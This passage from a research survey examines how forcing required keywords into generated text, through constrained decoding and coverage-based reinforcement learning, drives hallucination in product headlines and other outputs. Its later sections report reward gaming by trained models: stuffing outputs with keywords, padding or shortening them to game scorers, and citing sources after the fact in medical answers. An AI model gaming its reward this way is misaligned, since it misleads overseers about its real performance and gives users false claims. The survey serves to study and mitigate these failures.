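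Another approach is to design the input so that checking the answer requires no interpretation. A tester could delete the material from the jacket's record and ask for a headline that names it. "Nylon", "cotton" and "wool" would then all be unsupported, and a short program could count them. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) uses this design for forms with unanswerable fields, but free-text answers still required a judge model. That model agreed with a second judge 93% of the time, with a κ of only 0.61.

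This method gives an unambiguous count, but only of errors about the missing detail. For example, a program that searches for materials won't detect an invented folding hood. The resulting rate applies only to records with a known gap, so a shop would need to know how often its real records have such gaps to estimate how many of its headlines are wrong. The test should also include complete records, since a model that never names a material would otherwise get a perfect score.

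### Few words, implied claims and exaggeration

If a headline makes only one or two claims, its hallucination rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Averaging these rates over headlines gives a one-claim headline the same weight as a six-claim one, while pooling all the claims gives the six-claim headline six times the weight. Papers do not always state which method they use.

Short texts also leave out words that would show what a claim is about. "Nylon jacket, recycled" could mean that the nylon is recycled or that the jacket is second-hand. In a longer description, the next sentence would usually make this clear.

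Other claims are only implied. "Your jacket for rainy days" doesn't say "waterproof", but many customers would take it that way. A splitter that extracts only explicit attributes finds nothing to check, whereas a judge model told to consider implications may flag the phrase, and perhaps also flag "great for autumn".

Exaggeration is even harder to judge, because it is common in advertising and readers discount some of it. "The only jacket you'll ever need" is not in the record, but probably no one would call it a hallucination. Calling a jacket with a water-repellent coating "waterproof" is also an exaggeration, but a customer who relies on it could get wet. Model judges and people disagree most about exaggerated claims. In the search study, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the category "overstated" more strictly.

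The same headlines would get different hallucination rates under different published rules. *Interactor* (2026), a system for writing advertising descriptions, requires every feature to appear on the advertiser's page in identical or equivalent words and forbids the judge from using outside knowledge. *Design Your Ad* rejects exaggerated claims as well as false ones. FaithBench has a "benign" label for additions that are absent from the source but supported by world knowledge, and a "questionable" label for unclear cases. Calling a nylon jacket "synthetic" would be benign under FaithBench's labels, but an error under a rule that allowed only the record's own words. The FaithBench approach seems preferable because readers can choose whether to count the benign and questionable cases.

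### Lower rates from saying less

A model can reduce its hallucination rate by leaving out information, and a faithfulness measure can reward this. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scores property descriptions on the attributes they mention, such as price or number of bedrooms, so a description that gives the correct price and no other attributes gets a perfect score.

In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to write the opening sentence of a Wikipedia biography from a table of facts. In this dataset, 62% of the human-written sentences contain information that is not in the table, so a network trained on them learns to add such information. One remedy was to delete from the training sentences the words that a detector marked as unsupported.

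| | Standard training | Filtered training | Three-branch network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words marked as hallucinated | 4.20% | 0.74% | 1.43% |
| Mean length in words | 13.8 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| Precision | 79.75% | 80.90% | 79.00% |
| Recall | 45.02% | 42.48% | 46.40% |

Precision and recall here come from PARENT, which compares word sequences with both the table and a human-written sentence. Filtering cut the hallucination rate by more than four-fifths, but the sentences became shorter and recall fell. One man's table listed him as a professor, historian and encyclopedist, but the filtered network wrote only that he "is a professor".

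Rebuffel and colleagues also built a network that avoided the loss. It had separate branches for supported content, unsupported content and fluency, and they gave the unsupported branch little weight when generating text. This network hallucinated about a third as much as the standard one and had slightly higher recall.

These low rates may understate hallucination, because the same detector filtered the training data and measured the result. In a comparison with human labels, it found only 59.8% of the hallucinated words. Hallucinations it missed would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output. *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026), a study of résumé rewriting, has the same weakness. One of its detectors shares code with the defence under test, so some of its zero counts are automatic.

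Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured the effect of saying less in image captions, where a hallucination is an object that isn't in the picture and recall is the share of the real objects that the caption names. Lee compared an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with four versions of it that other researchers had trained to hallucinate less. All four hallucinated less, but they also named fewer objects. In one of them, RLAIF-V, the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 14.39% to 3.39%, while recall fell from 80.5% to 68.4%.

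To separate the two effects, Lee made the original model stop earlier by raising the score of the token that ends the text, until its recall matched that of the trained version. Any advantage left at equal recall could not come from naming fewer objects. The share of the improvement that early stopping reproduces is

s = 1 − (improvement at equal recall) ÷ (total improvement)

RLAIF-V's total improvement was 10.99 percentage points, of which 4.25 remained at equal recall, so s, the share that disappeared, is 61%. Across three of the four versions and two sets of 500 images, s ranged from 58% to 86%. The fourth version had improved too little for a stable estimate. The range does not hold on every benchmark. On a different one, RLAIF-V's share was only 20%, probably because it had lost little recall there.

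Matching the captions by length instead reproduced at most 22% of the improvement. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's (93 words against 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 against 3.2). Comparing headlines at equal word count would likewise prove little if one system fills its space with words like "stylish" and "must-have".

Lee also tried to recover the lost recall by adding objects that only the original model's caption had named, starting with those the model was most confident about. This brought recall to within a point of the original model's, but only 41 to 45% of the added objects were in the image. In the CHAIR-DPO version, the share of distinct objects that were wrong rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 26.9%.

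The study covers one model and one captioning prompt, and its captions had no required words. A keyword list limits how much a system can leave out, so the share due to omission could be quite different for headlines. Lee recommends reporting hallucination rates together with recall, and this advice also applies to keyword-constrained text.

### What a study should report

For keyword-constrained text, overall coverage is not a good enough substitute for recall, because it counts both keywords the model should use and keywords it should not apply to the product. Suppose two more systems write headlines for records like the jacket's, where each record has two supported and two unsupported keywords.

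| | Supported keywords covered | Unsupported keywords asserted | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| System D | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Both have the same coverage, but D leaves out half of the true selling points and asserts every false one. A study should therefore label each keyword as supported or unsupported before generating text, and report the two groups separately. For supported keywords, it should report how often the model used the keyword correctly, attached it to the wrong thing or left it out. For unsupported keywords, it should report how often the model asserted the keyword, mentioned it without making a claim (as in "compare our waterproof models") or left it out.

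The study should separately count invented details outside the keyword list, such as the folding hood. It should report hallucination rates per claim and per headline, with the number of claims and headlines and a confidence interval for each rate, and publish its rule for exaggeration. If a judge model did the counting, the study should also report the model's false positives and false negatives against human labels for individual claims, since an agreement percentage alone can hide a large bias.

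Finally, the same model should write headlines for the same records without the keyword list, to show how many of the hallucinations the keywords cause.

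## Forcing words into the output during decoding

A decoding algorithm can guarantee that a headline contains a required word, such as "waterproof", however low a probability the model assigns it. Many possible headlines contain the word, and decoding methods differ in which one they produce.

Suppose a model given the jacket's record assigns nearly all its probability to three headlines. "Men's nylon jacket with hood" is faithful and has a probability of 0.90. "Waterproof nylon jacket with hood" makes a false claim and has a probability of 0.08. "Nylon jacket with hood, waterproof rating not stated" includes the word "waterproof" without making a false claim and has a probability of 0.02.

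### Beam search with required words

Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding method, takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss a better text that begins with a less probable token, so many systems have used beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts, or candidates, at once. At each step, beam search extends every candidate with every possible next token, scores each extension by its probability, and keeps the best K (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). With a large enough K, it would return the faithful headline, which is the most probable of the three.

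Ordinary beam search may drop a candidate containing "waterproof" early on because other candidates are more probable. Grid beam search, which Chris Hokamp and Qun Liu introduced in 2017, groups candidates by how much of the required wording they contain and compares them only within each group. At each step, a candidate either continues freely and stays in its group or adds a required word and moves to the next group. The search returns the best finished candidate from the group that has all the required words.

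If "waterproof" is required, the faithful headline never reaches that group. Of the other two, the decoder picks the false one, which has a probability of 0.08 against 0.02. Without the requirement, the model would have written that headline 8% of the time, but with it, the model writes it every time.

Searching for the most probable text also tends to favour short texts, because each added token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Welleck and colleagues cite translation research in which an exact search often returned an empty text. A bare claim like "waterproof" is usually shorter than an accurate, qualified one, so the search probably favours it for its length too.

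Sources disagree about how strictly grid beam search enforces keyword constraints. Welleck and colleagues discuss it among strict methods, while Iso (2022), in *AutoTemplate*, calls it a soft method that often misses keywords. Some implementations may reach a length limit before including every required keyword.

NeuroLogic decoding, from 2021, replaces the list of words with a logical formula, which it enforces through a modified beam search. For the jacket, the formula could be

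(nylon) ∧ (hood ∨ hooded) ∧ (waterproof ∨ water-resistant)

The headline must contain at least one word from each bracket, but the record supports neither word in the last bracket. A later version adds lookahead, which generates some tokens beyond each candidate to estimate whether the candidate will meet the constraints.

### Conditioning on a word

Many applications sample from the model's probabilities instead of searching for the most probable text. The correct way to sample under a constraint is to keep only the texts that meet it and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If C is the set of texts containing the required word, then

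p(x | c, x ∈ C) = p(x | c) · 1[x ∈ C] ÷ Σ p(y | c), summed over all y in C

Here c is the input, and 1[x ∈ C] equals 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the probability that the model would have used the word without being forced to, which is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 in the jacket example. Dividing by this sum gives the false headline a probability of 0.08/0.10 = 80% and the harmless one 0.02/0.10 = 20%.

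The constraint raises the share of false headlines from 8% to 80% only by removing the faithful headline that the model would normally have written. The model still gives the false headline four times the probability of the harmless one.

A more careful model might not do better. If it wrote the faithful headline 99.9% of the time, the false one 0.08% and the harmless one 0.02%, conditioning on the word would again produce 80% false headlines. A low hallucination rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor predictor of the rate under a forced keyword. Most texts containing "hood", which the record supports, presumably use it truthfully, so conditioning on that word would do little harm.

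Rejection sampling produces exactly this distribution. The software generates complete drafts until one contains the word and discards the rest, which for the jacket takes ten drafts on average. A shop that regenerates each headline until it passes a keyword check is using rejection sampling.

### Masking one token at a time

Discarding whole drafts is slow, and there is no guarantee that an acceptable one will ever turn up. For fixed formats such as JSON, a notation for records with named fields, developers generally use token masking instead. They write a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and the software sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. In the notation used here, the formula that Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured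 Generation in LLMs*, give for this is

q(xₜ) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) · 1[xₜ is allowed] ÷ αₜ

where αₜ, the "feasible mass", is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking restricts what the decoder can emit but doesn't guarantee that the output is semantically correct. If a product form has a field called "waterproof" and the grammar allows only "true" or "false", the decoder has to return one of them even when the record has no entry for that field. Usman's grammar-enforced PhantomFill test involves a similar situation.

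Masking also differs from sampling correctly under the constraint. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that exact conditioning would weight each possible token by the model's probability of going on to complete a valid text:

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c, C) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) · P(valid ending | x₁, …, xₜ, c)

The last factor is the total probability of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical to compute exactly. A mask replaces this factor with 1 if any valid continuation exists, however improbable, and with 0 if none does.

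*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the distortion with a grammar that has 17 valid strings, all equally probable under the model. Each should appear 1/17 of the time, but masking produces other frequencies. To see how this can happen, suppose the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that start with 1, and the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every digit. The mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so half the outputs start with 0. The only valid way to complete these is 00000, so that string has a probability of 1/2, while each of the other sixteen has a probability of 1/32.

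Something similar happens in the jacket example if the only rule is that the headline cannot end before "waterproof" appears. At first the mask does nothing, because the three headlines start with different words and any of those words could still lead to a text with the keyword. In 90% of runs, the model generates "Men's nylon jacket with hood", where it would normally stop. The mask prevents it from stopping, so the software has to continue with tokens to which the model gave almost no probability.

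| Headline | No constraint | Exact conditioning | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's nylon jacket with hood | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Waterproof nylon jacket with hood | 8% | 80% | 8% |
| Nylon jacket with hood, waterproof rating not stated | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Men's nylon jacket with hood, plus a forced ending | About 0% | About 0% | 90% |

If every forced ending were ", waterproof", 98% of the headlines would be false, compared with 8% if every ending were ", waterproof rating not stated". Masking can therefore do better or worse than exact conditioning, depending on endings that the model would hardly ever write by itself.

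### When the right answer meets the constraint

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if that answer satisfies the constraint and the prompt and expected format stay the same. At each step, the software divides the answer's original probability by the feasible mass (the total probability of the allowed tokens), which is at most 1, so the answer's probability rises or stays the same. If the constraint excludes the correct answer, masking reduces that answer's probability to zero.

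In tests on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompts and formats were the same. They attribute most of the accuracy losses in earlier studies to mismatched prompts and formats.

Reddy and colleagues attribute more of the problem to masking itself. If a model would normally begin its answer with "Ok", forcing it to begin with a bracket makes it continue from text it was unlikely to write, which can make the rest of the output worse. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only the answer in JSON. It returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the JSON, it returned 14, the correct value of x. Across six models and four datasets, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

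The two papers' formulas are compatible. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid answer, but it can raise the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the right one. Nguyen and colleagues also count a correct answer in an unusable format as wrong, which makes unconstrained decoding look worse than a human reader would judge it.

Their proof is of limited help with keywords because it assumes a single correct answer, and a product can have many truthful headlines. Under masking, "Nylon jacket with hood, waterproof rating not stated" keeps its 2% probability, as the proof guarantees. But the two truthful headlines had a combined probability of 92% before masking, and if all the forced endings falsely call the jacket waterproof, the chance of a truthful headline falls to 2%. Drafting first would not solve this either, because a truthful draft would probably leave out "waterproof"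 and the second step would still have to add it.

### Loss of fluency

Most experiments with forced words have measured whether the text reads well rather than whether it is true. *LexC-Gen* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2024) generated English sentences full of words from a bilingual dictionary, so that a program could translate them word by word into languages with little training data. The paper compared two ways of getting ten random dictionary words into a text. One was to train a model to use words listed in its prompt. The other was to force the words during beam search, using a model whose prompt did not list them.

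Classifiers trained on the forced texts were less accurate. Yong and colleagues looked through some of the texts and found that many just strung the words together. This check was informal, and forcing in ten unrelated words that the model isn't given in advance is an especially hard test. Such a string hardly asserts anything in ordinary prose, but it can in a product title, because shoppers would read "jacket nylon hood waterproof recycled" as a list of features.

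Jolly, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Search and Learn*, inserted only details that the source supported. They trained a small model, T5, on 420 restaurant records with descriptions, and its output covered 84% of the values in new records. Their software then tried each missing value at every position in the sentence and kept the version with the highest probability under the model. This guaranteed full coverage, but one ungrammatical result described a restaurant as "near crowne plaza high customer rating in riverside area not family friendly hotel".

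To smooth out such sentences, Jolly and colleagues retrained the model, adding the search output for another 1,680 records to its training data. The retrained model still covered 98.35% of values without the search. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to another language model, fell from 234 for the raw search output to 160. Annotators saw no false information in 50 of the retrained model's descriptions, but they did not rate the raw search output.

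That output shows how poor fluency can cause a factual error. In the record, the restaurant is not family-friendly, but in the garbled sentence the phrase seems to describe the hotel. Fluent text can also be wrong. A human-written description of the same restaurant calls it "kids friendly", which contradicts the record, yet Jolly and colleagues list it as containing all the values.

AutoTemplate avoids most of the loss of fluency. Iso trained models to write a sentence with numbered blanks, which a program then fills with the required words. For a news summary that had to mention Japan and Akihito, the model wrote a sentence about [blank 1] changing its laws to let the emperor, [blank 2], abdicate. Every summary in the evaluation contained all its required names, while a system that listed the names in the input included them all in 75% of summaries on one news dataset and 86% on another.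 An automatic classifier rated AutoTemplate's summaries about as grammatical as those of an ordinary model.

Iso states that meeting the constraints does not guarantee faithfulness. The model cannot get the names wrong, because it doesn't write them, but it does write everything said about them. The names also came from human-written summaries, not from the articles. One of the datasets consists of BBC articles, and Maynez and colleagues found that its summaries often contain information that is not in the articles. Some required names were therefore probably missing from the articles, and the 100% success rate would count them as successes.

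### Tests that measure faithfulness

Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness in *DeAL*, but with a length limit instead of keywords. Falcon 7B and MPT 7B summarised 176 BBC articles in at most ten words each. The decoding software extended each candidate by up to 32 tokens and added a bonus to its score if the result met the limit. A human annotator rated each summary as faithful or unfaithful.

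| Method | Falcon: within limit | Falcon: faithful | MPT: within limit | MPT: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the prompt | 16% | 79% | 3% | 86% |
| Limit in decoding only | 44% | 48% | 53% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 72% | 53% | 86% |

Falcon's faithfulness dropped sharply when only the decoding software applied the limit, and mostly recovered when the prompt also mentioned it. The remaining difference between using both the prompt and the software and using the prompt alone was not statistically significant. Telling the model about a constraint before enforcing it therefore seems sensible, and could also have helped with the forced words in LexC-Gen.

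These models are old and small, and the ratings are uncertain because ChatGPT, as a second rater, rated all the summaries highly factual and hardly agreed with the human annotator. A length limit is also a milder constraint than an unsupported keyword such as "waterproof", because a model can meet a ten-word limit by leaving things out, which wouldn't make the keyword true.

Much of the 2026 research on constrained decoding measures accuracy on mathematics and logic problems. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) tests hallucination more directly, in programming, where models sometimes invent features that a code library doesn't have. The study used a grammar to rule out such features during decoding. This reduced invented features on one benchmark, Odex, while results on two others varied by model. The study draws its constraints from the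 library itself, so it doesn't show what happens when software forces in a word that the source does not support.

### Asking again until every word appears

People who use a model through a company's interface usually cannot run their own beam search. Interfaces often let them ban or discourage a word, but forcing one in is harder, so they have to keep prompting the model for it. The "divide and conquer" method of Li and colleagues automates this. A program prompts the model for a text with all the keywords, checks which are missing, prompts for another text with only the missing ones, and merges the two texts. It repeats this until no keywords are missing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

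With fifteen keywords, the method cut the share of Llama 2 7B outputs missing at least one keyword from about 96% to 3% within four rounds. Discarding failed outputs and trying again helped much less. Five volunteers rated 20 samples from GPT-4o and found hardly any loss of quality. Coherence averaged 4.88 out of 5 with the method and 4.94 without it. Li and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, even though one of their tasks was to write client profiles from records of age, employment and other details.

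A model may leave out a required keyword by mistake. When Li and colleagues required compound words, GPT-4 split 42% of them, and in one example a model turned "courthouse" into a basketball court beside a house. Asking again is reasonable after such mistakes. But a model may also leave out "waterproof" because the jacket's record does not support it, and the program counts that as a failure too.

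If the first headline for the jacket covers "nylon" and "hood", the second request asks only for "waterproof" and "recycled". Both of these keywords are unsupported, compared with half of the original list. The model may well write a fluent sentence about a waterproof jacket made of recycled material, which the program then merges into the accurate first headline.

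## Training models on coverage and constraint rewards

Unlike decoding methods and repeated requests, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that it includes required words more often without relying on either. Training adjusts the model to increase a reward, and for keywords a short program can compute that reward for every output.

### How a check becomes a training signal

The training software gives the model a prompt, samples several outputs and scores each one. It then adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less probable, and repeats this over thousands of prompts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the method, the adjustment depends on each output's advantage, which compares it with the other outputs for the same prompt:

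advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose the reward is coverage and the model writes four headlines for the jacket. Three are "Men's nylon jacket with hood", which scores 0.5, and one is "Waterproof jacket in recycled nylon, with hood", which scores 1. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each accurate headline has an advantage of −0.58 and the false one has an advantage of +1.73. Training therefore makes the accurate headline less likely and the false one more likely.

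Because of the division, the size of the gap doesn't affect the advantages here. A penalty of 0.2 for each unsupported claim would lower the false headline's score to 0.6, but the advantages would still be −0.58 and +1.73. With a penalty of 0.3, the false headline scores 0.4 and the signs reverse. A penalty just below the threshold (0.25 for the jacket) would therefore leave the advantages in this group unchanged, while one just above it would reverse their signs without reducing their size.

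If all the outputs for a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that never invented details would therefore not learn to invent them, but if it does so even rarely, some groups of outputs will include invented details that training can reinforce.

### Rewarding checkable instructions

IFEval, the best-known test of checkable instructions, has 25 kinds of constraint, including required keywords, length limits and formats. A short program verifies each one. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on it, some with as few as two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned to follow those 25 kinds of constraint and few others. They wrote 58 new kinds for a harder test, IFBench, and another 29 for training.

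Each training prompt combined an ordinary task with one or more constraints. A program checked whether the output satisfied each constraint, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The main run used GRPO, with 16 outputs per prompt, to train a version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. A later run added a second score to the reward.

| Test | Before | Constraint reward | Constraint reward and preference score |
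|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFEval, keyword category | 79.3 | 95.4 | Not reported |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | Not reported |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | Not reported |

The constraint reward was very effective at improving constraint following. Keyword constraints had some of the biggest gains on IFEval, and training on them directly seems to matter, since dropping keywords or length limits from training hurt the IFEval score more than dropping any other category of constraint. Sampling from the model during training mattered too. On the same prompts, GRPO, which samples this way, scored 89.65 on IFEval, while a method that learns from a fixed set of good and bad outputs scored 79.67.

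The loss was on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so the model had not become worse at everything. Pyatkin and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to grade answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts without seeing the constraints. On both, it graded the original model's answers higher than the trained model's.

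In one extreme case, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to make the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and the word "interview" at least five times. The model repeatedly printed those five words in bold and never mentioned the flowers.

This is over-optimisation, which means raising a measured score past the point where it still tracks what it was meant to measure. It does not show that hallucination rose, because the flower shop output contains no claims and nobody counted unsupported claims in the other outputs. The fall on AlpacaEval 2 could reflect stilted writing, ignored questions, invented facts or a mixture of these.

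Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand to exclude prompts where a model could satisfy either the task or the constraint but not both. This makes it a fair test of instruction following, but it also leaves out cases like the jacket, where the model must use "waterproof" and the record doesn't support it.

### Adding a preference score

To pull the model back towards answering the question, Pyatkin and colleagues brought in a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. With V for the constraint reward and S for the reward model's score, the final reward F is

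F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

The cutoff of 7 was roughly the reward model's average score. This version lost 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 12.2, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The two runs aren't strictly comparable, because the second used eight outputs per prompt instead of 16.

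The formula would not protect the jacket headline. A shop could treat the keyword list as one constraint worth 1 point, or each keyword as a constraint worth 0.25 points.

| Headline | One constraint | Four constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with a good preference score | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two inventions, with a good preference score | 2 | 2 |
| Two inventions, with a poor preference score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

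The false headline reads well and follows the prompt, so a general reward model would probably score it highly. If the shop replaced the preference score with a reliable check against the record, the accurate headline would score higher in the right-hand column, 1.5 to 0.5. It would still score lower in the middle column, where an output that fails the constraint gets no credit for quality.

### Training experiments that measured faithfulness

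An older experiment did measure faithfulness before and after training, though without keywords. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied text. They then trained it on about 257,000 examples of general instruction following, excluding tasks that came with a source.

The second stage raised the model's instruction-following score, as graded by GPT-4, from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness, as scored by an entailment model, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and on answers in the model's own words, even though the prompts included an instruction not to add new information. It fell only slightly when the model just had to copy a phrase from the source.

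Longer answers could have explained the result, since they leave more room for error and the responses in the instruction examples were much longer than the summaries. Wu and colleagues therefore looked separately at outputs no longer than the reference answer and at outputs more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, and more in the longer one.

Conversely, Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, became more faithful after training on source-based tasks, but its instruction-following score dropped by 37.9%. Among outputs of similar length before and after training, the score still dropped by 22%.

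This looks at least partly like forgetting. Each second stage left out the skill taught in the first, and mixing the two kinds of data gave a better balance than training on either alone. The researchers then had the mixed model write several answers to each prompt, scored them for both qualities and trained the model on the best ones. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over plain mixing, and instruction following held steady. So the conflict came more from the training data than from the two aims themselves. The experiment also differs from training on keyword rewards, because it used example answers instead of reinforcement learning, and "instruction following" meant the general quality of open-ended answers.

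In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, summarize the evidence with a citation for each claim, and then answer a question. They first trained it on worked examples that a program had screened for faithfulness, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the fabrication rate, the share of claims that had no citation or were not supported by the cited text, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had apparently learned to answer from memory and attach sources afterwards, since its accuracy fell by only 5 points when the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. Such an answer can recommend the right drug but cite a 38% reduction in heart problems when the trial found 14%.

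A judge model graded five qualities, and their average rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved. An overall quality score would therefore have hidden the drop in factual support, from 3.25 to 2.82.

This is the clearest case here of a checkable reward raising hallucination. The researchers report the same pattern in a model twice the size. However, the reward was for correct answers, not required words, so it neither rewarded nor penalised unsupported claims. A coverage reward in the jacket example would reward such claims, which should make the problem worse, but the medical experiment cannot show by how much.

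### What models did when the reward was coverage

Summarisation gives a more direct test of coverage. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model with only half a billion parameters to summarise groups of news articles or scientific abstracts. A larger model extracted topic phrases from each source and each summary. Coverage was the average similarity between each source topic and the closest summary topic. Precision was calculated the same way, but matched each summary topic to the closest source topic.

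They trained versions on coverage alone, on precision alone, and on the harmonic mean of the two.

| Reward | News: coverage | News: precision | Science: coverage | Science: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 0.543 | 0.671 | 0.554 | 0.555 |
| Precision only | 0.534 | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.578 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.542 | 0.681 | 0.558 | 0.567 |

Training on coverage alone lowered precision by about one point compared with training on the harmonic mean. On the scientific abstracts, it did not even give the best coverage. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries from their trained models and found no sign of summaries overloaded with topic words, perhaps because the reward included a term for matching a target length.

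These differences are small and concern topics rather than facts. A summary that reverses the outcome of an election could have perfect topic precision. The topics also came from the source documents, so the model was never rewarded for including a topic that the source lacked. The shop's list is a harder case because the source may not support words like "waterproof" and "recycled".

A kind of coverage reward arose by accident in a commercial search engine. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at TikTok that rewrites a user's search query, taking into account the video the user has just watched. The reward was higher when the search engine's relevance model matched the rewritten query to videos people had clicked, and lower when it matched the query to videos they had ignored.

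During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer while the reward kept improving, because the model had learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. Extra keywords raised the score because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to word overlap and the clicked videos covered a wider range of interests than the ignored ones. The relevance model also processed only the first 30 tokens, so text past that limit did not lower the score. Monitoring length and cut-off rates revealed the problem, which the reward could not have shown.

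To correct this, Wen and colleagues multiplied the original reward by two factors:

reward = original reward × min(25/L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^cut

Here L is the length in tokens, and "cut" is 1 if the rewrite hit the limit and 0 otherwise. A rewrite at the 30-token limit loses only about 3% of its reward. Yet in a comparison of two models trained on the same week of data, the penalty reduced average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of cut-off rewrites from 82% to 38%. The other measures improved slightly. Training compared the two best of 30 rewrites with the two worst, so a small penalty could probably change which rewrites counted as best.

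A search query doesn't assert anything, so the extra keywords were not hallucinations in the usual sense. Extra words come closer to hallucination in *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a model lists the emotions a person shows in a video clip. The reward compared the list with human labels. Synonyms didn't affect the score, and each additional word was another chance to match a label, so the model produced long lists.

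Lian and colleagues tested three penalties for lists longer than the human one. When people chose y words and the model listed o, they multiplied the reward by 1/(o − y + 1), y/o, or log y/log o. If the model lists six words and people chose three, these factors are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. All three penalties stopped the long lists, but the score fell from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The first penalty, the strictest, made the reward deteriorate during training, so they recommend the other two.

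Naming an emotion that the person does not show is an unsupported claim about the clip, and guessing more emotions in the hope of a match is much like adding "waterproof" in case it counts. But some of the extra words were synonyms of correct ones, and the study does not report how many were wrong.

### A perfect score in one sentence

Models can also game a list of requirements by writing less. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write artificial scientific abstracts that resemble a private collection without revealing it. Each prompt listed eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of experiment. A language model extracted these attributes from the generated abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt.

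Reinforcement learning made the generated abstracts match the specified attributes better, but they stopped resembling real abstracts. One output was a single sentence about memory and synapses in fruit fly larvae, and it matched all eight attributes. Some attributes were easy to meet by leaving things out, such as the requirement to mention no specific disease.

An artificial abstract is invented anyway, so invention was not the fault here. The model that wrote the abstracts raised its reward with shorter outputs, the query rewriter and the emotion model with longer ones, and the flower shop model with repetition. The strategy a model learns depends on the reward and on what it already tends to write. A rise in coverage alone therefore doesn't show that hallucination has risen, and someone has to read the outputs to find out.

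For the abstracts, an upper limit on length would have been useless. Hu and colleagues instead kept the model close to full-length examples. They had the original model write several abstracts for each prompt, kept the one that matched most attributes, and trained on these examples alongside the reward:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + γ × loss on the examples

The weight γ started high and shrank during training. The resulting model matched the attributes about as well as the one trained on the reward alone, and its abstracts stayed close in style to the real ones. This method is risky for a shop because, if it chose examples by coverage, it would often pick the headline with invented details from among several, and the model would learn from that headline twice.

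### Subtracting hallucinations from the reward

The most obvious remedy is to have a judge count unsupported content and take it off the score. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) do this in *PRISM*, a system that reads the internal activity of a language model and lists the instructions which that model has received. A judge model compares the list with the real instructions:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination rate − length penalty

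The hallucination rate is the share of listed items that are unsupported. The length penalty applies to lists more than one and a half times as long as the real list or less than half as long.

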